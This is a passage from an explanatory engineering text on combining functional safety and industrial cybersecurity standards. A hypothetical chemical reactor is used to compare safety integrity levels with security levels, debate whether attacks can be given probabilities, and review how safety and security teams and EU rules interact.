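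The listed requirements also leave a gap. If an intruder steals an engineer's login, the controller will treat a change to 280 as authorised and raise no alarm. Level 4 for use control would also require a second person to approve actions that could seriously affect the process. The reactor's owner instead buys a controller with a key switch that can't be turned remotely, and has the engineers keep the switch in the "run" position, in which the controller rejects all changes.

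The conduits also need detailed rules, and Medam and Quinelato point out that a security level does not itself select them. The process computer has to read temperatures from the safety controller but never needs to write to it. An identity check alone would let the process computer do both, so the conduit also needs a rule that allows reads and blocks writes. In their car-factory example, they derived 23 rules from 37 threats. They did this on paper, so the example shows how to derive rules but not how well the rules stop attackers.

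Finally, the protection must not disable the shutdown. ISAGCA stresses that access control, or a firewall that closes in an emergency, must not prevent a safety function from acting. The reactor meets this condition because its sensors and valves are wired directly to the controller and do not depend on the firewall.

### SIL 3 does not imply SL 3

SIL and SL both run from 1 to 4, but their levels don't correspond. Each step up in SIL cuts the probability of failure tenfold, whereas an SL describes an attacker, and nobody can say how many times harder an SL 3 attacker is to stop than an SL 2 attacker. Meeting one target also doesn't ensure the other is met, since a shutdown system with SIL 3 hardware might accept a new trip temperature from anyone on the network, and even the best firewall can't fix a corroded valve.

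Unlike the security target, the safety target depends on how often the reactor's temperature runs high. The reactor needs SIL 2 partly because this happens once in ten years. If it happened once a century, the shutdown could fail on as many as one demand in 40, and SIL 1 would be enough. The security target would stay the same, because an intruder can turn off the cooling at any time.

Walkington and Sugavanam suggest that a plant's SL will generally be higher than its SIL, because an attack can affect many systems at once and harm people outside the site. Those effects are a good reason for a demanding security target, but SL and SIL have no common unit, so one cannot really be "higher" than the other. The reactor has SIL 2 and SL 3, but an identical shutdown in a locked room with no network connection might need SIL 2 and only SL 1.

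Security requirements can become outdated even if the plant stays the same, because attackers acquire better tools, whereas a SIL calculation remains valid as long as the valves keep failing at the same rate. Medam and Quinelato cite an August 2026 advisory from American agencies about attackers who were using AI to help develop tools against Siemens controllers exposed to the internet. Such tools could let somebody with generic skills carry out an attack that used to require a specialist. The requirements in part 3-3 date from 2013, so a plant that meets all the SL 3 requirements may not stop an SL 3 attacker today.

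### Developing a secure controller

Part 4-1 covers how suppliers develop their products, and a company that follows IEC 61508 will already be doing much of what it requires. exida, which certifies products to both standards, lists configuration management, traceable requirements, documented design, repeatable tests, reviews, staff competence and control of changes among the common elements. Because IEC 61508 treats these in more detail, exida argues that a process that complies with it also meets the general requirements of part 4-1, and that suppliers can save money by assessing both together. exida has a commercial interest in this argument, but the overlap is real, since a review that catches a mistyped 280 will also catch one that a colleague entered deliberately.

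Security adds threat modelling, in which the developers map how data moves through the product, where it crosses from less trusted to more trusted parts, and how somebody could attack it. ISAGCA says they must address, before the product is released, the problems they find, and must update the model periodically. Unlike a hazard analysis, a threat model can easily go out of date while the product stays the same, for instance when a researcher publishes a way to break its encryption.

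Security testing also differs from safety testing. The safety test with readings of 181 °C checks that the controller does what the specification requires. A tester looking for vulnerabilities might send a temperature 10,000 digits long, which no working sensor would produce, to see whether the controller crashes or starts running part of the message as a program.

The supplier also has to keep issuing security patches after the sale and guard the private keys that prove a patch is genuine. The plant must then decide whether it can safely install a patch while the shutdown system is running.

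The 2018 edition of part 4-1 is in force. The comment period for a draft of the second edition, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems*, closed in December 2025. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a planned amendment that would align part 4-2, which covers the technical requirements for components, with the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act.

### Checking the achieved level

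The reactor's owner could support its reliability target with 1,200 simulated emergencies, because realistic trials are a fair sample of real emergencies. Attacks cannot be sampled this way, because an attacker looks for the case the testers missed. If hired testers fail to break into the safety zone in two weeks, the owner learns only that those testers could not do it in that time, and criminals who have the same controller to study may have six months.

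Assessors therefore mostly check whether the required protections are present and working. For components, a technical specification from IEC (2025) provides an evaluation method, but it doesn't specify tools for penetration testing and covers only products developed under part 4-1. For whole plants, ISASecure's *ACSSA-100* describes separate schemes for inspecting and certifying a site. These checks are worthwhile, but they don't measure how often an SL 3 attacker would fail. "SL-A 3" means roughly that the plant has the protections listed for SL 3.

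The achieved level can also fall soon after an assessment. Suppose an assessor finds the key switch set to "run" on Monday. On Friday an engineer turns it to "program" to make a small correction and forgets to turn it back. An intruder with a stolen login can now change the trip temperature, although the certificate is unchanged. To account for such lapses, the series also grades how consistently people follow procedures, on a maturity scale from 1 (improvised and often undocumented) to 4 (measured and continuously improved). ISAGCA describes part 2-2 as combining the achieved level with operating and maintenance practices in one rating. ISA released it as a technical report in December 2025, according to Automation World's *ISA Releases New Cybersecurity Guidance for Industrial Control Systems Protection* (2025).

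## Whether an attack can be given a probability

SIL and SL have no common unit, so anyone estimating how often the vessel will burst from any cause needs a numerical estimate of how often attacks succeed.

### An attack in the reactor calculation

Counting only failures of the two feed valves, the vessel bursts by accident 9.6 × 10⁻⁵ times a year, or about once in 10,000 years. Now suppose that once in 1,000 years, on average, an intruder takes over both computers at the plant, turns off the cooling and stops the safety controller from shutting the valves. With d for the number of high temperatures a year and a for the number of successful attacks, the rate of bursts is:

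d × PFDavg + a = 0.1 × 9.6 × 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻³

That is one burst in about 900 years. The attack term is so large because the intruder creates the high temperature and controls both valves, which leaves no further small probabilities to multiply by. A second valve therefore reduces only the accidental term.

| Successful attacks | Bursts a year, one valve | Bursts a year, two valves | Improvement from the second valve |
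|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.1-fold |
| Once in 100,000 years | 8.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.4-fold |
| Once in 1,000 years | 1.9 × 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.7-fold |
| Once in 100 years | 1.1 × 10⁻² | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 1.1-fold |

Accidental failures, including those of the sensors and the controller, come to 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ bursts a year, and the owner agreed to tolerate 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. That leaves 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year for attacks, or one successful attack in 20,000 years. No plant has records that could confirm such a figure.

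*Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) carries out this kind of calculation for a chemical reactor. LOPA (layer of protection analysis) is a common way of choosing a SIL, in which engineers multiply the frequency of a triggering event by the failure probability of each protection. The multiplication is valid only if the protections fail independently. Independence is a reasonable assumption for physical failures, because plants normally give the control and safety systems separate sensors, valves and power supplies. But the two systems' computers often exchange data, and an intruder can use that link to get from one to the other.

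Suppose an intruder has a 10% chance of taking over the process computer and a 1% chance of breaking directly into the safety controller. If these events were independent, the chance of both would be 0.1%. If the intruder can also cross from the process computer to the safety controller half the time, the chance of both rises to 5%. Tantawy and colleagues would estimate such chances with attack trees, which are diagrams of the possible routes, and with penetration tests. They note that attacks don't arrive at random intervals the way equipment failures roughly do. The formula can still be used because it needs only the average number of attacks per year, but someone has to supply that average.

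### Faults that an intruder can trigger at will

Records of normal operation are a poor source for that average. The safety controller described earlier freezes on one sequence of readings in a million. The 1,200 simulated emergencies that could support the reactor's reliability target would have about a 0.1% chance of including that sequence. But an attacker can buy the same controller and test it with random sequences. At 100 a second, testing a million takes less than three hours, and the attacker then has to send the plant only one that freezes the controller.

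In *The Notion of Security Risk*, Ladkin calls the rate of accidental failure the chances "in the wild". This rate applies only while nobody knows how to cause the failure. Ladkin gives the example of an electrical protection device that malfunctions about once a year, which the safety analysis allows for. If an intruder reprograms the device to malfunction, and does so again each day after staff notice and reset it, the hazard occurs daily.

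### Grading the obstacles instead

Ladkin concludes that engineers should not assign probabilities to attackers' motives. No engineering concept helps to estimate the probability that someone able to damage a plant has just quarrelled with a lover and wants to wreck something. The social conditions behind an attack can also change greatly while the equipment stays the same. For example, if the reactor's owner announces redundancies, more people with passwords may hold a grudge by the next day.

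Ladkin would instead grade a vulnerability by the obstacles that remain before somebody can use it. Suppose the reactor's safety controller, when its key switch is on "program", accepts a new program without checking who wrote it. The flaw could pass through five levels:

| Level | What exists | At the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A vulnerability that nobody knows about | The supplier shipped the flaw years ago |
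| 2 | Knowledge of the vulnerability, but no exploit (a working means of using it) | A researcher notices that the check is missing |
| 3 | An exploit | Somebody writes a program that holds the valves open |
| 4 | A way to get the exploit into the system | An engineer leaves the key switch on "program" and a contractor plugs in an infected laptop |
| 5 | An installed exploit | The program is in the controller, waiting for the temperature to pass 180 °C |

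An attack that only sends bad inputs, such as the sequence that freezes the controller, needs no installation, so level 3 is the highest level that applies to it.

Ladkin then combines three things into a measure of risk: the highest level for attacks from outside, the highest level for attacks that modify the system, and the severity of the resulting hazard. Each level also carries a label, "automatic" if the attack can run by itself or "induced" if a person has to carry it out. With the key left on "program", the reactor's flaw would score:

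⟨ external: none; internal: automatic, level 4; severity: two deaths ⟩

Ladkin calls this measure "possibilistic" because it describes what somebody could do with the means available and leaves out how likely anyone is to do it. When the engineer turns the key back to "run", the flaw drops to level 3, and the team can agree on that without discussing anyone's state of mind.

The measure has weaknesses, though. Attackers have good reason to keep their exploits secret, so a flaw that the owner records at level 2 may be at level 3. The measure also gives no way to trade level against severity, so an owner who can fix only one flaw can't use the score to choose between a level 4 flaw that could spoil a batch and a level 2 flaw that could burst the vessel.

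Ladkin's objection to probabilities is also weaker for common crimes. Insurers can estimate burglary rates without knowing why any particular burglar steals, because individual motives average out over thousands of burglaries. Attacks on shutdown systems are much too rare for motives to average out. *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016* (Cusimano and Gale, 2018) lists several well-known attacks on industrial systems since 2010, but describes only one, the Triton malware of 2017, as aimed at a shutdown system.

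### The case for estimating likelihood anyway

Cusimano and Gale, of the consultancy aeSolutions, nevertheless reject the view that nobody can estimate the likelihood of a deliberate act. They ask how the people responsible for security at the Olympic Games could begin without some way of assessing risk. IEC 61511 requires plants to describe the likelihood of security events as well as their consequences. ISA treats risk as likelihood times consequence so that an owner can decide which risks to reduce first. An owner with a limited budget has to rank the risks, and will probably rely on unstated guesses about likelihood if they refuse to write their estimates down.

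Their solution is to split likelihood into threat and vulnerability. They use a framework called FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), which splits threat further into how often attackers come into contact with a system and how often they then act. Suppose that intruders with a stolen login reach the reactor's network ten times a year, and that one in 100 of them tries to sabotage the reactor. That makes 0.1 attempts a year. If an attempt succeeds only when the key switch happens to be on "program", which is 1% of the time, then the rate of successful attacks is:

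10 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻³ a year

The result is once in 1,000 years, as in the earlier calculation. Splitting the estimate into inputs is useful because the plant can check some of them, for example by logging the position of the key. But asking what share of intruders decide on sabotage is another form of Ladkin's unanswerable question. If each of the three inputs could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the result could be between once in 37 years and once in 27,000 years. That range is too wide to establish what the owner needs to know, which is whether the frequency is below once in 20,000 years.

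Cusimano and Gale acknowledge that no database of frequencies exists for cyber events, so they treat likelihoods as relative. Their method follows IEC 62443-3-2. Operators, engineers, IT staff and safety specialists meet in a workshop and grade each threat on the company's own scales. The scores can help an owner decide which scenario to work on first, but because they are relative, the owner should not add them to a measured failure rate.

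### Attackers who respond to the defence

American homeland security officials used a similar formula to prioritise protection against terrorism: risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, and vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) traces the formula to nineteenth-century forecasts of flooding on the Thames. It works well for floods, because historical records show how often a river rises and engineers can model whether a levee will hold. For terrorism, the council accepted the three factors as a way of organising the problem but found their product "not an adequate calculation tool". The factors usually depend on one another, so a defender who changes one may change the others.

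Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, had already criticised the formula for leaving out such correlations. For example, an intruder who can see the reactor's key switch will wait until it is on "program", and then nearly every attempt succeeds. The rate of successful attacks becomes 0.1 a year, a hundred times the product, even if the analyst was right about how many intruders would try and how often the key was on "program". Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, point out more generally that an attack's chance of success depends on the attacker's patience, which does not appear in the formula.

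Attackers can also do research. Brown and Cox imagine a terrorist choosing between attack A, with a 30% chance of success, and attack B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one, cutting its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting each to 200,000. The formula predicts attack B, so the defender should protect heavily against B. But suppose the terrorist can find out in advance whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't. These are the expected deaths on their figures:

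| What the attacker can find out first | Heavy protection against B | Light protection against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each will work (choosing A if both will) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

If the defender doesn't know what the attacker can find out, light protection is the safer choice, because its worst result is much better. Brown and Cox recommend this kind of hedging. Cox also recommends models in which the defender chooses a defence after working out the attacker's best response to each option.

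Records of past attacks don't necessarily help either. In another invented example from Brown and Cox, the defender sees only the bottom row of this table:

| Attackers | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups succeed about twice as often with B, but the defender would conclude that A is the greater weakness. A looks easier only because the elite attackers mostly used it. If the defender strengthens the protection against A and the attackers move to B, each group's success rate will roughly double.

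Publishing a ranking of likely targets could make the ranking wrong, because attackers who read it might avoid the target ranked most likely, expecting it to be well guarded.

Practitioners of probabilistic risk analysis reply that every probability depends on what the analyst knows, whether the event is an earthquake or a terrorist attack. Ezell and Collins (2011), in *Letter to the Editor*, objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove that the proposed alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot consider facts that only the attackers know, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim.

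Brown and Cox are right about the logic, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula misranks real targets. The National Research Council found that the validity and reliability of the department's methods were untested except for natural disasters, so the formula's defenders had no good evidence on this either. Brown and Cox also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research, in which experts' forecasts of political events were slightly less useful than random guesses. That is a reason to be cautious about experts' estimates, although forecasting a war differs from judging whether someone can break into a chemical plant.

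### Deciding without a full probability

Engineers have several ways to avoid estimating the whole probability, and each supports some decisions but not others. One is to rate an attack's feasibility, typically by scoring the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment it would require. Purewal, in *Cyber Security*, describes a simplified assessment for British plants that bases vulnerability on exposure and difficulty and combines it with consequence. Such ratings help an owner decide which vulnerabilities to fix first, or which attackers a zone must withstand. But they are not frequencies, and they can change suddenly. Finding the sequence that freezes the safety controller takes some skill and a spare controller, but once somebody publishes it, anyone who can send readings to the controller can use it.

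Another way is to give a range. Suppose the reactor's engineers are confident only that successful attacks happen between once in 100 years and once in 100,000 years. The total for the whole shutdown is then between 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.0 × 10⁻² bursts a year. The target of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ lies inside that range, so the engineers can't say whether the plant meets it. They may still be able to choose between two purchases. A third feed valve would prevent about 8 × 10⁻⁶ bursts a year. An alarm that sounds when somebody leaves the key on "program" would prevent between 9 × 10⁻⁶ and 9 × 10⁻³ if it stopped nine successful attacks in ten. On that assumption, the alarm would prevent at least as many bursts as the valve at the bottom of the range and about a thousand times as many at the top.

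Engineers can also estimate the chance that an attempted attack succeeds, and leave the number of attempts until later. *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) assesses consequences and vulnerability before the likelihood of a threat. This works well for comparing designs against the same attacker, for example the reactor with and without a link between its two computers. It also shows how rare attempts must be for a design to meet its target. If 1% of attempts succeed, the reactor meets its target only if somebody attempts sabotage less than once in 200 years, which nobody could vouch for. But the 1% has to refer to a specified attacker, because a patient intruder who watches the key switch will succeed far more often than a penetration tester with two weeks.

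The most cautious approach is to assume the attack occurs. If an intruder already controls both of the reactor's computers, no program can be relied on to stop the feed. A mechanical temperature switch wired into the valves' power supply could still stop it, because the switch contains no software. The assumption therefore supports adding such a switch, or deciding that some event must be made physically impossible. It doesn't show whether the switch is worth more than a different safety measure that costs the same.

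Nuclear plants come close to this approach. IEC's *Nuclear facilities* (2024), a technical report on how they manage cyber risk, lists determining the likelihood of an incident among eleven challenges. Rowland, Sladek and colleagues explain in *Development of a New IEC Technical Report on Cybersecurity Risk Management* that accidents starting with a cyberattack are too rare to provide useful statistics, and that the industry lacks well-defined limits for acceptable cyber risk. The industry therefore judges the risk to equipment important to safety almost entirely by consequence. Operators consider a system's safety category when they assign it a "security degree", and give the most demanding systems the most protection. They use several layers of protection in case attackers know of vulnerabilities or techniques that nobody has disclosed.

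Judgements about attackers still enter through the "design basis threat", the nuclear industry's version of a threat model. Rowland and colleagues report that uncertainty about adversaries makes the design basis threat hard to use in formal risk management. The reactor's owner faced the same problem on a smaller scale when choosing SL 3 over SL 4.

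## Deciding how the safety and security teams work together

The reactor's safety engineers have set a target of SIL 2 for the shutdown, and its security specialists have chosen SL 3. The owner still has to decide how the two groups will work together. They can work separately and hand over finished results, keep separate processes but exchange information at planned points, or merge everything into one process.

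### Separate work and the security environment

IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), usually known as IEC TR 63069, is a technical report on using IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together. Its central idea is a "security environment", defined as an "area of consideration where all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective". In *IEC TR 63069*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Ladkin (2019) reduces the method to four steps. The security team assesses the threats and chooses countermeasures. Together, these countermeasures form the security environment. The safety team then analyses hazards, assuming that security is assured, and development continues as usual from the results.

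The technical report adds three guiding principles. Security measures should protect the safety functions, and engineers should evaluate those functions assuming that the protection works. Safety measures should not weaken security measures. Finally, the two sets of measures should be compatible.

At the reactor, the security team would install the firewall and the key switch, and tell the safety team that the safety zone is protected. The safety engineers would then calculate their one failure in 500 without considering intruders.

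Some suppliers already divide the work this way. OPC UA Safety, the OPC Foundation's specification for sending safety messages between machines, contains no security requirements. The foundation requires a threat and risk analysis of the finished application, but its compliance tests assume that the underlying communication is secure enough. A supplier can test a product without knowing where customers will install it, and each customer has to check whether the assumption holds there.

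### Why engineers want to keep the concerns apart

*Safety and effective or not cybersecurity countermeasures*, an exchange on the same mailing list, defends the assumption with the example of a railway interlocking, the equipment that prevents signals from sending two trains into each other's path. An attacker who could overwrite its program might make it do anything, including cause a collision. One contributor asks how anyone could design a safe device without assuming that security measures prevent this. A mechanical temperature switch would partly solve the problem at the reactor, but a backup that simple is much harder to find for an interlocking.

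Ladkin (2019) reports in *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508* another argument that engineers heard while revising the standard. It was that IEC 61508 need not mention cybersecurity, because it does not explicitly mention electrical safety, which has its own standards. The analogy is weak because an electric shock from the controller's cabinet is an additional hazard that another specialist can deal with separately, while an intruder can cause hazards already on the safety engineers' list.

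Safety and security are also treated separately for organisational reasons. Ladkin (2019) explains in *Duty of care and engineering functional-safety standards* that safety departments consist mostly of engineers, while security departments traditionally looked after fences, locks and guard dogs. Many of these departments are poorly prepared to work closely together. Ladkin (2019) reports in *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity* that some very large companies used their separate departments as an argument for separate treatment in the standard. Ladkin accepts that guidance should allow for such divisions, but would rather have the departments overcome them than write them into a standard.

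### What separate teams can miss

Ladkin's first objection to the security environment is that nobody has to check whether it is complete. *"Protected" Environments* (Ladkin, 2018) gives the example of a computer in one building that controls a turbine in another, with readings and commands sent over cables, perhaps through a repeater. Engineers who assume that the environment is secure will add a checksum to catch messages garbled by electrical noise, but will see no need for encryption. An employee with access to the repeater can then replace the messages with false ones that have correct checksums.

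Ladkin prefers the definition of a security environment from ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body. Under that definition, a security environment lists the assumptions, the assets, the threats and the people who might carry them out. The reactor's security team would then give the safety engineers a more useful description, such as "protected against outsiders up to SL 3 while the key is on 'run', but not against an engineer who holds the key". The safety engineers could see what the security measures didn't cover and ask for a mechanical switch.

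The more serious objection is that nobody has to compare the two teams' requirements. Ladkin imagines an airport where one engineer wants the terminal open around the clock so that travellers can always use the vending machines, and another wants it open only when a guard is on duty. Each requirement is reasonable, but somebody has to notice that they conflict. At the reactor, the two teams could finish their documents without discovering that they had chosen different controller outputs during an attack.

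The published IEC report partly addresses this criticism. It has clauses on trade-off analysis and on a risk assessment above the two separate ones, and its third principle is that measures should be compatible. But a technical report is only guidance, so it can't oblige a company to make the comparison. The computer scientist Martyn Thomas was harsher than Ladkin, and in *A Comment on IEC TR 63069* (Thomas, 2020) called the document "a misleading guide". In 2022, Ladkin reported a proposal to turn the IEC report into a technical specification, which would contain requirements. IEC still lists the first edition as a technical report, and CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards, confirmed its own version in February 2026.

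Isolated teams also cannot test each other's assumptions and tend to assume the best, according to *Integrating Functional Safety and Cybersecurity* (2025), a guide from BSI, the British standards body. At the reactor, for example, the SL 2 target for the control zone relies on the shutdown, but an intruder who can read the maintenance schedule may choose a day when the shutdown is out of service.

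The teams can misread even a written handover if they use the same words differently. IEC TR 63069 contains a table of twelve terms with multiple definitions. A project Ladkin worked on compared the two standards and two related guides and found 68 such terms.

### Planned exchanges between two teams

Nikita Johnson and Tim Kelly of the University of York developed the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (2019) to connect the teams' work while keeping the teams separate, an approach they call "independent co-assurance". Each team uses its own methods, but the two meet at agreed synchronisation points to exchange specified information. The framework's technical part traces how a condition in one field affects the other, such as how a vulnerability can cause a hazard. Its organisational part covers issues including who is responsible for an exchange and whether they are competent to use what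 they receive.

For the reactor, the exchanges might look like this:

| When | The safety team supplies | The security team supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | A trip temperature above 200 °C could kill two people | Both the workstation and the contractor's laptop can change it |
| Requirements | The valves must shut when they lose power | The controller must reject changes while the key is on "run" |
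| Design | A list of every signal the shutdown needs | Proof that closing the firewall blocks none of them |
| Operation | Dates when engineers need the key on "program" | News of vulnerabilities and patches |

The last row could help the security team catch the engineer who leaves the key on "program" on a Friday, because the team would know when to expect it back on "run". The teams need each other even more during an incident. BSI notes that faults and attacks can produce the same symptoms, and recommends investigating both explanations in parallel. If a feed valve fails to close, a safety engineer working alone might replace it and restart the reactor while the intruder is still in the controller.

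*Inadequate Risk Analysis Might Jeopardize The Functional Safety of Modern Systems* (2018) tried a simpler kind of coordination, adding security threats to the hazard analysis in IEC 62061, a safety standard for machinery. In a case study, this revealed hazards that the usual analysis would have missed. The result is good evidence for including threats in a hazard analysis, but it doesn't show whether a competent security team working separately would have found the same hazards.

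Plants can also assess threats to their safety equipment with a procedure that NAMUR, an association of automation users in the process industries, published in 2017 and revised in 2024. According to NAMUR's *NA163 IT Security Risk Assessment for Safety-Related PCT Equipment has been revised* (2024), the new edition covers plants that use the same controller or programming workstation for normal operation and for safety. The reactor's engineers use one workstation to program both of its controllers, so their setup is of this kind.

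If the teams meet every three months and a researcher publishes a working attack the day after a meeting, the safety engineers may not hear about it until the next one. The teams therefore need to agree on events that trigger an exchange, as well as dates for planned ones. They also need someone with authority over both budgets to settle disagreements that regular meetings may leave unresolved.

### Security inside the safety case

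The two teams can also start from the safety case that the plant already needs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. In *Security-Informed Safety* (2013), Robin Bloomfield, Kateryna Netkachova and Robert Stroud examined how an attack could undermine each claim, argument and piece of evidence in such a case. They found that a significant part of a safety case may have to change. For example, it needs new claims about the supply chain and about malicious events after installation, and it must allow for protection that weakens as attackers improve.

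The reactor's safety case might claim that both valves shut when two sensors read above 180 °C, and support this with 1,200 simulated emergencies. Those simulations tested only the program in the controller at the time, so the case also needs a claim that the plant is still running the same program, supported by evidence such as a cryptographic check and a log of the key's position. If the case also relies on having two valves, the engineers must limit that argument to accidental failures.

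This method brings the two teams' work together at a point where somebody has to judge whether the plant may operate. It also lets the security specialists justify each request by pointing to the safety claim that depends on it. The approach has spread beyond research papers. Bishop (2019), in *Cybersecurity for safety in IEC 61508-3*, mentions a code of practice for security-informed safety on the railways, which the consultancy Adelard wrote for a British government security agency. Bishop says most of its roughly 30 pages of clauses are generic enough for other industries.

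The weakness is that the safety case determines what people look at. Theft of the product recipe affects no safety claim, so the security team must deal with it elsewhere. Reviewers can also miss an error in the original argument if they only ask how an attacker might break it.

### One process for accidents and attacks

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, and William Young argue for a single process in *An Integrated Approach to Safety and Security Based on Systems Theory* (2014). They treat accidents and attacks as failures to control a system. In both cases, the team first decides which losses are unacceptable, then finds the states that could lead to them and the constraints that would prevent those states. An attack is intentional, unlike an accident, but the loss is the same. They criticise security work that begins with a list of threats, because it can become a series of responses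 to particular attackers. The owner can control the system but not most of the attackers.

At the reactor, a merged team would start with the two deaths and write one constraint, that the feed must stop whenever the temperature exceeds 180 °C. It would then use a method such as STPA-Sec, a security extension of the hazard analysis STPA, to look for every way of violating that constraint. The same analysis would include a 280 typed by mistake and one entered maliciously. The team might see that a mechanical temperature switch protects against both, whereas two separate teams might each have bought a different partial solution that was more expensive.

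This is the strongest argument for merging, and it works best early, while engineers can still change the design. Later work needs specialists, such as someone who knows how valve stems corrode and someone else who can test the controller's encryption. A merged team that hires mostly safety engineers could easily produce a good list of constraints and a poor threat model. It could also lose an independent check, since two teams with different assumptions may catch each other's mistakes, while a mistaken assumption in a merged team affects all its work.

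The formal assessments also remain separate. An assessor for IEC 61508 will ask for failure rates and systematic capability, and one for IEC 62443 will ask for zones and security levels. A merged team would still have to produce both sets of evidence.

The best choice for the reactor's owner is probably to have the safety and security teams do the first analysis of losses and hazards together, then work separately on specialised tasks, with required exchanges planned throughout. A supplier that cannot know the customer's plant can reasonably keep the teams separate if it records its security assumptions. The arguments for all three arrangements rest on examples, because serious attacks on shutdown systems are too rare to show which arrangement prevents the most harm.

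### What the safety standards require

Whatever the owner prefers, the standards set some minimum duties. IEC uses "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation, and the difference matters here. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* collects the relevant clauses:

| Clause | Duty | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508-1:2010, 7.4.2.3 | Determine hazards, including those from reasonably foreseeable malicious action | Shall |
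| The same clause | Analyse security threats if malicious action is reasonably foreseeable | Should |
| IEC 61508-1:2010, 7.5.2.2 | Analyse vulnerabilities in order to specify security requirements | Should |
| IEC 61511-1:2016, 8.2.4 | Assess the security risks to the shutdown system | Shall |
| IEC 61511-1:2016, 11.2.12 | Design the system to be resilient against the identified risks | Shall |

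The reactor's owner follows IEC 61511, so both the assessment and the resilience are compulsory. A company that follows only IEC 61508 could skip the two recommended analyses. Ladkin points out that even if the company carried them out, the standard does not explicitly require it to act on the threats it finds.

"Reasonably foreseeable" is also hard to apply. Ladkin asks whether anyone in 2009 could have foreseen an attack like Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Many engineers would say no. Now that others can study Stuxnet, an attack of that kind looks foreseeable, but a small company with a few centrifuges could still argue that no government would bother to attack it.

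This has legal consequences. Britain's HSE has used IEC 61508 as a benchmark when deciding whether to take enforcement action after somebody has been hurt. Ladkin argues that a company's duty of care requires it to identify and reduce hazards from attacks, whatever the standard recommends. An engineer who does only the minimum in the standard might therefore still fail to meet the legal requirement.

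Ladkin proposed that the third edition of IEC 61508 make it compulsory to do the security analysis, write security requirements and meet them. A rival proposal would have removed security from the hazard analysis. When the first full draft appeared in 2022, Ladkin complained that it "essentially completely left out" cybersecurity.

The later drafts fall between the two proposals. The scope published for comment in Britain requires engineers to consider malicious and unauthorised actions during the hazard and risk analysis, but excludes the precautions that would prevent them. In that text, IEC calls protective measures "essential" if a cybersecurity assessment has found a reasonably foreseeable risk, but it gives no detailed requirements for them and refers readers to IEC 62443. The catalogue entry for the version that went to its final vote in November 2026 also limits the security requirements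 to the hazard and risk analysis, and IEC points to TR 63069 for coordination.

IEC 61511 has not changed, so its compulsory security assessment still comes from the 2016 edition of Part 1. IEC (2026) sells a package called "IEC 61511:2026 SER", dated 13 February 2026, but it contains that same edition with its 2017 amendment.

### European rules on protection against corruption

European law is moving towards treating safety and security together, at least for machines. Under the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, which is due to apply from 20 January 2027, connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazardous situation. Manufacturers must also protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption, and the machine must record evidence of interventions in that software. If this rule applied to the reactor's shutdown system,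 its maker would have to protect the trip temperature against both careless engineers and intruders. The regulation would more clearly cover a packing machine elsewhere at the plant.

The regulation sets the goal but leaves much of the method to standards. CENELEC's draft prEN 50742 is meant to supply a method. *Converging Safety and Security* (Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl, 2026) describes the draft's "safety-related security levels", which depend on how much harm corrupted data could do and how exposed the machine is. Level 0 requires no specific security measures, for instance because the machine is isolated. Level 1 covers accidental or low-effort interference, level 2 moderately capable attackers and level 3 sophisticated ones. Level 4 may apply to very exposed systems with a critical effect on safety. These levels are not the SLs of IEC 62443, although both scales use level 3 for sophisticated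 attackers.

Beuster and colleagues also measured how such protection affects a wireless link between sensors and a controller. Without safety or security features, one radio track could serve eight devices. The safety protocol made the messages longer and cut this to four, and adding authentication cut it to two, so eight protected sensors would need four tracks instead of one. The cryptography itself added only 0.36 milliseconds to an average delay of 1.5. The capacity loss comes from one short-cycle wireless setup and is weak evidence about wired equipment like the reactor's.

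European standards are normally voluntary, and a manufacturer may prove conformity with legal requirements in other ways. Once the European Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a manufacturer who follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Following a draft such as prEN 50742 gives no such presumption.

The Cyber Resilience Act, (EU) 2024/2847, covers products with digital elements more broadly and would apply to a safety controller sold on the European market. Its manufacturer must design the product securely, ship it with a secure default configuration and handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period. The duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents began on 11 September 2026, and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Beuster and colleagues note that the act does not explicitly address how a cyberattack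 could affect a safety function, and they interpret prEN 50742 as an extension that does. A supplier could fix the controller's default password to comply with the act, but the reactor's owner would still have to work out what happens to the vessel if an attacker gets past the new password.

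## Analysing accidents and attacks in one model

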